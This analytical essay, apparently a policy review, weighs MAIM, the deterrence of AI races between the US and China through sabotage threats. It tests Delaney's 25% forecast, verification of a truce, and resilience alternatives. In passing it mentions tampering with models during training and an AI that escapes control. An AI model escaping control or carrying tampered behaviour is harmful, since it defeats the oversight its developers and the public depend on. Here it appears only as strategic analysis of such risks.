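If *C* is zero, as the RAND commentary roughly assumes, a state gains by racing unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If *G* is 100, *C* has to exceed about 11 to deter the state when sabotage works nine times in ten, and 100 when it works half the time. The less reliable sabotage is, the more a rival needs to threaten something beyond the project, which is why Abecassis expects MAIM to shift toward punishment.

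But *C* probably isn't zero. A state that stops short of a recursion can keep its chatbots, its datacenters and most of its ordinary AI research, and a serious attack could destroy many of these along with the dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the threat to especially risky methods so that a rival has something safer to switch to. The gain *G* would also shrink if the state making the threat agreed to stop too, because a state loses less by stopping when it doesn't fall behind. The RAND objection is strongest against a demand that one country give up advanced AI altogether while the other carries on.

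Sabotage could also succeed without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with American models during training, or simply claim to have done so. If the United States couldn't rule out tampering, it might hesitate to trust those models with weapons or military planning, and it would need that trust to turn an AI lead into a DSA.

Any such advantage for the saboteur may be temporary. The commenter on Delaney's review estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a government could hide it far more easily.

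### Would the United States back down?

Delaney's case for American restraint begins with the public, which doesn't much care about a DSA but would care about avoiding a nuclear war if the danger became obvious. An outcome in which both countries survive as major powers would also satisfy most American aims, so there should be room for a deal. (He concedes in a footnote that public opinion may have little influence on foreign policy in the short term.)

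China could make a deal easier by slowing down too. Delaney thinks China would probably provoke escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, but that if it were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself. In September 2026, Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown, but Delaney is describing a government much more frightened than the present one seems to be. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theoretic study for RAND, Root (2026) also finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

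This reasoning is weaker if China mainly fears American dominance rather than a loss of control. China might then use the delay to catch up, and American hawks would assume it had planned to.

Hawks could win the argument in Washington even if a deal were in the national interest, because giving in to sabotage would look weak. A president might avoid looking weak by presenting a slowdown as a response to America's own safety concerns. The problem is deeper if American leaders think like offensive realists, who hold that great powers seek dominance because nothing else makes them secure. Such leaders might accept a considerable risk of war for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage.

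US leaders might also mistake a serious threat for a bluff, since Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little follow-through. Gradual escalation would help to correct that mistake, but only if the early attacks clearly came from China and did obvious harm.

The United States could also try to make its projects harder to stop by moving them into hardened underground datacenters or spreading training across many sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a more resilient AI ecosystem to deter conflict. Mazarr likewise wants the United States to disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's. If this worked, Washington would have little reason to back down. But Hendrycks and Khoja say a state that hardens its projects while refusing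 inspections would confirm its rivals' suspicions, and construction takes long enough for those rivals to act first.

Delaney's third premise makes the choice sound starker than it is, because the United States could retaliate with sabotage of its own and keep building instead of backing down or risking a world war. The commenter on his review thinks this option makes a major war unlikely, because hawks would have to explain why the country should escalate when it could quietly intensify its cyberattacks. But the same option also makes it easier not to back down. If China stuck to covert attacks, the most likely result would be the one Abecassis saw in the exercises, with both countries sabotaging each other and neither stopping. A 60% chance of an American retreat therefore looks too high for mild attacks, though it may be reasonable for attacks that China would be much more reluctant to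 launch.

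## The 25% estimate and whether the outcome is desirable

Delaney multiplies his credences in the three premises to get the probability of descriptive MAIM:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252.

Delaney had not changed these figures in his Substack post by July 2026, and the copy of his review on the IAPS website has the same figures.

Small changes to the inputs change the result a lot. Raising each of the three credences by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. Someone would get 18% if they put the first premise at 60%, because Chinese officials have said so little about an American ASI, and the third at 50%, because the United States could absorb mild attacks.

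The commenter who is 90% confident that China will worry enough to sabotage American AI gets a much higher figure. For mild attacks he multiplies 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7, which is about 60%. For extreme attacks he reports about 17%, although replacing his 95% with his 20% gives only 13%. (Multiplying 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.2 does give 17%, so he may have left out the chance that the United States backs down.)

The commenter's 60% and Delaney's 25% estimate different things. The commenter's 95% is the chance that China tries the milder methods, whether or not they delay the United States by six months. He considers their effectiveness only in his third figure, where he says it accounts for most of his uncertainty. The two men's disagreement may therefore be smaller than the gap between their totals.

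### What the number measures

Delaney says he is treating the premises as "largely independent", but the multiplication doesn't require that. For any three claims,

P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2).

Delaney defines his second and third premises as conditional on the earlier ones, so the formula applies however closely the premises are related, but the relationship matters when he chooses the numbers. To estimate the third, he has to imagine a China so frightened that it has already seriously damaged American AI. Its threats would be more believable than China's threats are today, so an estimate based on today's China would be too low.

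The second premise's six-month test causes more trouble. On Delaney's figures, the chance that attacks delay American AI by at least six months is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, before the United States decides whether to back down. Yet he describes the final 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. Read literally, his premises make 25% the chance of a narrower event, in which China's attacks cause that delay and the United States then backs down.

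Delaney may also have counted some doubts twice. One of his reasons against the third premise is that attacks may fail to constrain American AI, and he defends his 60% credence in that premise partly by saying that China could sabotage "somewhat effectively" without nuclear weapons. But if the second premise is true, the attacks have already worked to some extent. Some doubt could remain, since the United States might lose six months and then resume work underground. For example, if removing the double counting raised his credence in the third premise to 75%, his overall estimate would rise from 25% to about 32%.

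A more charitable reading is possible, because Delaney's explanation of his 60% for the second premise covers only how hard it would be for China to begin attacking, not whether the attacks would work. He may have estimated the chance of a serious attempt and left its effectiveness to the third premise, as the commenter did. In that case, 25% is a fair summary of his views, and the mistake is in the definition.

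Neither reading fully supports his stated conclusion that the United States will not develop ASI unilaterally. A country that loses six months of a two-year lead may still develop ASI first and alone. Even a retreat could be temporary, and the forecast has no end date.

The calculation also leaves out the cases where deterrence works best. If American leaders hold back because they expect sabotage, China never has to attack, and the second premise is false. But Delaney's conclusion covers threats as well as attacks, so the probability of these cases should be added to the 25%. If that probability were 10%, for example, the total would be 35%. These cases would be hard to identify afterwards if the president presented the slowdown as a safety measure.

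### What would hold a truce together

If the threat of sabotage persuades both countries to slow down, Delaney thinks the arrangement would depend on verification to last the years or decades that safe development might need.

Without verification, each government would know that its rival could gain enormously by cheating. Suspicion alone would give it a reason to restart its own project, and signs of that restart would confirm the rival's suspicions. The truce could collapse even if both governments preferred to keep it. Espionage helps only partly, because a spy who finds nothing can't tell whether the rival is honest or hiding its work well. Inspections would let an honest government prove that it was complying.

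They would have to be very good. If the chance that somebody completed a secret project were 5% each year, the truce would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty.

The same commenter doubts that it would last even that long. He expects a few years of persistent, low-level sabotage, which could end in two ways. Cheaper training might let the United States use a secret site, and China might not learn of the project until the run was well under way or complete. Or AI agents might make the labs' software provably secure and replace the human employees whom spies recruit. In either case, China might give up on sabotage and speed up its own work. He thinks the result would be a fast takeoff, probably in secret and under great pressure. Inspectors could guard against a secret site by tracking chips, but only while a dangerous project still needed a lot of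 them.

The US and Chinese governments have started to discuss superintelligence, but the agreements they have described don't include inspections of AI projects or limits on their development. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But in late September Donald Trump said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

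The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both sides want a human involved before any major military operation begins, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

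This agreement does little for MAIM. It concerns how armed forces use AI, so a company could run an intelligence recursion without breaking it. The incident channel could help more, because a government could use it to explain that a datacenter failure was an accident or that an intrusion was a warning. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit, and Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

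### Is it better than a race?

Normative MAIM could be right even if the forecast is pessimistic, since an unlikely outcome may still be worth pursuing. Delaney approaches the question through three simplified scenarios:

- MAIM leads to a US-China war that becomes nuclear. The value of this scenario depends on how bad such a war would be, especially for humanity's long-term future.
- MAIM leads to a negotiated settlement and a long joint slowdown. Its value is the chance of solving alignment (making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States and China share.
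- China doesn't attack, and the United States races to ASI alone. Its value is the chance of solving alignment without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States dominates.

He assigns no numbers, but invented ones show how the comparison works. Let an American-dominated future with aligned AI be worth 1 and a shared one 0.8. Suppose the chance of solving alignment is 60% with a slowdown and 40% in a race. The slowdown is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the race 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Let nuclear war be worth 0. If *w* is the risk that seeking MAIM ends in nuclear war, and it otherwise ends in a slowdown, then seeking MAIM is better when

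(1 − w) × 0.48 > 0.40,

which means that *w* must be below about 17%. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different limits:

| Change to the invented numbers | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|
| No change | 17% |
| A shared future is worth 0.6, not 0.8 | None: the race is better even with no risk of war |
| The chance of alignment in a race is 10%, not 40% | 79% |
| Nuclear war is worth 0.2, not 0 | 29% |

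In the second row, the slowdown is worth only 0.36, so someone who puts a low enough value on sharing the future with China should prefer the race. The third row matches Delaney's remark that if alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause, some military strikes may be justified to force the United States to slow down. The fourth row concerns recovery from nuclear war. The products give no value to a future with misaligned ASI, so setting nuclear war at 0 as well treats the two outcomes as equally bad. Someone who expects the survivors to rebuild would give nuclear war a higher value and accept more risk.

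These limits are too favorable to MAIM because they are based on the assumption that every attempt ends in either a slowdown or a nuclear war. Delaney also mentions a limited war and a race that continues without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, among other possibilities. Suppose an attempt to establish MAIM brings about a slowdown with probability *s* and nuclear war with probability *w*, and otherwise the American race goes ahead as before. With the original numbers, the attempt is worthwhile only if *w* is less than a fifth of *s*. If the chance of a slowdown were 25%, the risk of nuclear war would have to be below 5%.

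Even 25% may overstate the chance of a desirable outcome. Delaney's forecast counts a six-month delay, but his favourable scenario involves a long joint slowdown. Six months spent repairing sabotaged datacenters might do very little for alignment.

On the other hand, this comparison assumes an unrealistically peaceful race, since US policymakers can't ensure that China doesn't attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect escalation in any uncooperative race, with or without MAIM as a policy. If they are right, the relevant risk is only the additional chance of nuclear war from encouraging MAIM, and clear rules for sabotage might even lower the total risk. Burdette and Demelash, by contrast, estimate a low risk of preventive war, which makes the unregulated race look safer.

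### Policies that pull in opposite directions

Delaney argues that people who prefer MAIM should want datacenters in remote places, away from critical military and civilian sites, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. People who prefer an American race, he argues, should want hardened datacenters and training spread across many sites, so that work could continue under attack.

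Supporters of MAIM and supporters of racing should also want China to believe different things. Supporters of MAIM would make China more worried about a race to ASI, and would draw up war plans so that leaders who suddenly decided to stop a rival had better options. Supporters of racing would reassure China that the United States does not intend to crush it, while promising severe retaliation for any sabotage. Delaney recommends that people who strongly dislike China controlling much of the future also favor promising such retaliation.

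Mixing the two programmes could be worse than following either one. If one group convinced China that an American ASI would destroy it while another moved American datacenters underground, China would have more reason to attack and fewer mild ways to do it. Anyone who can influence only one of these policies therefore has to consider what everyone else is likely to do.

The sharpest conflict is over cybersecurity. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not pursue security level 5, the highest level on RAND's scale for protecting AI models. That level aims to stop the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. Weaker security would let China see what American labs were doing and sabotage them with malware, so it would have less need for missiles.

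But weak security also makes theft easier. If China stole a model, others could then steal it from China. Terrorists and criminals might break into the American lab themselves. Threats to destroy datacenters would not deter a group that had none, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's original strategy also includes keeping dangerous models away from such groups.

A lab could in principle aim for a middle level of security, strong enough to stop criminals but not China's best hackers. This may be hard to maintain, because AI that finds software flaws gives small groups abilities that only states used to have. Inspections could replace some of the visibility that weak security gives rivals, which would let labs protect their models better. But inspections would not let rivals sabotage a lab with malware, so if the agreement broke down, missiles would still be the main threat to a lab that admitted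 inspectors but kept hackers out.

Some of Delaney's recommendations apply whichever outcome a person prefers. He wants more research on verification, so that governments could enforce a pause if they chose to, and more research on alignment, which would shorten the pause they needed. In the invented example, raising the chance of alignment in a race from 40% to 50% would make the race worth 0.50, slightly more than the slowdown. Alignment research could weaken the case for MAIM while making the future better.

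He also wants the US government to take AI risks more seriously and monitor domestic research more closely. This is less obviously safe than the other two, since officials who learn how powerful ASI could be might decide to race for it.

### Resilience as an alternative

RAND researchers have proposed ways to reduce the risk of war without relying on sabotage. Mazarr calls his version "Resilient Equilibrium". He proposes mutual promises not to attack and hardened, dispersed datacenters. He also wants the United States to improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

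Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his view, secure retaliation kept the peace, whereas MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent. The objection that nobody could retaliate against a state with ASI applies only if one state can gain that much power. He doubts that one can, because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still need time to make new products. He thinks the greater danger is a series of separate emergencies, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI that escapes control.

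Mazarr concedes that a single, obvious threshold could change this, and that leaders might act on false beliefs about one. His strategy also requires each country to feel confident that it is keeping up. Current American chip restrictions make that difficult for China, since they exist partly to keep it behind. A promise not to attack Chinese datacenters would do little to reassure the Chinese government if it expected to lose the race anyway.

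Frelinger and Mueller similarly worry that an all-out race becomes dangerous when states expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy, published in April 2026, includes a more resilient AI ecosystem and ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing, AI-enabled military forces. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its long-term options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

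Neither strategy would provide the extra time for alignment that makes a successful MAIM attractive in Delaney's comparison. With the invented numbers, a shared future reached at racing speed is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, less than either the slowdown or the American race. Mazarr's programme includes work on alignment and control, and if AI advances as gradually as he expects, governments could correct failures as they appeared. They would have much less time to do so if an intelligence recursion took only months.
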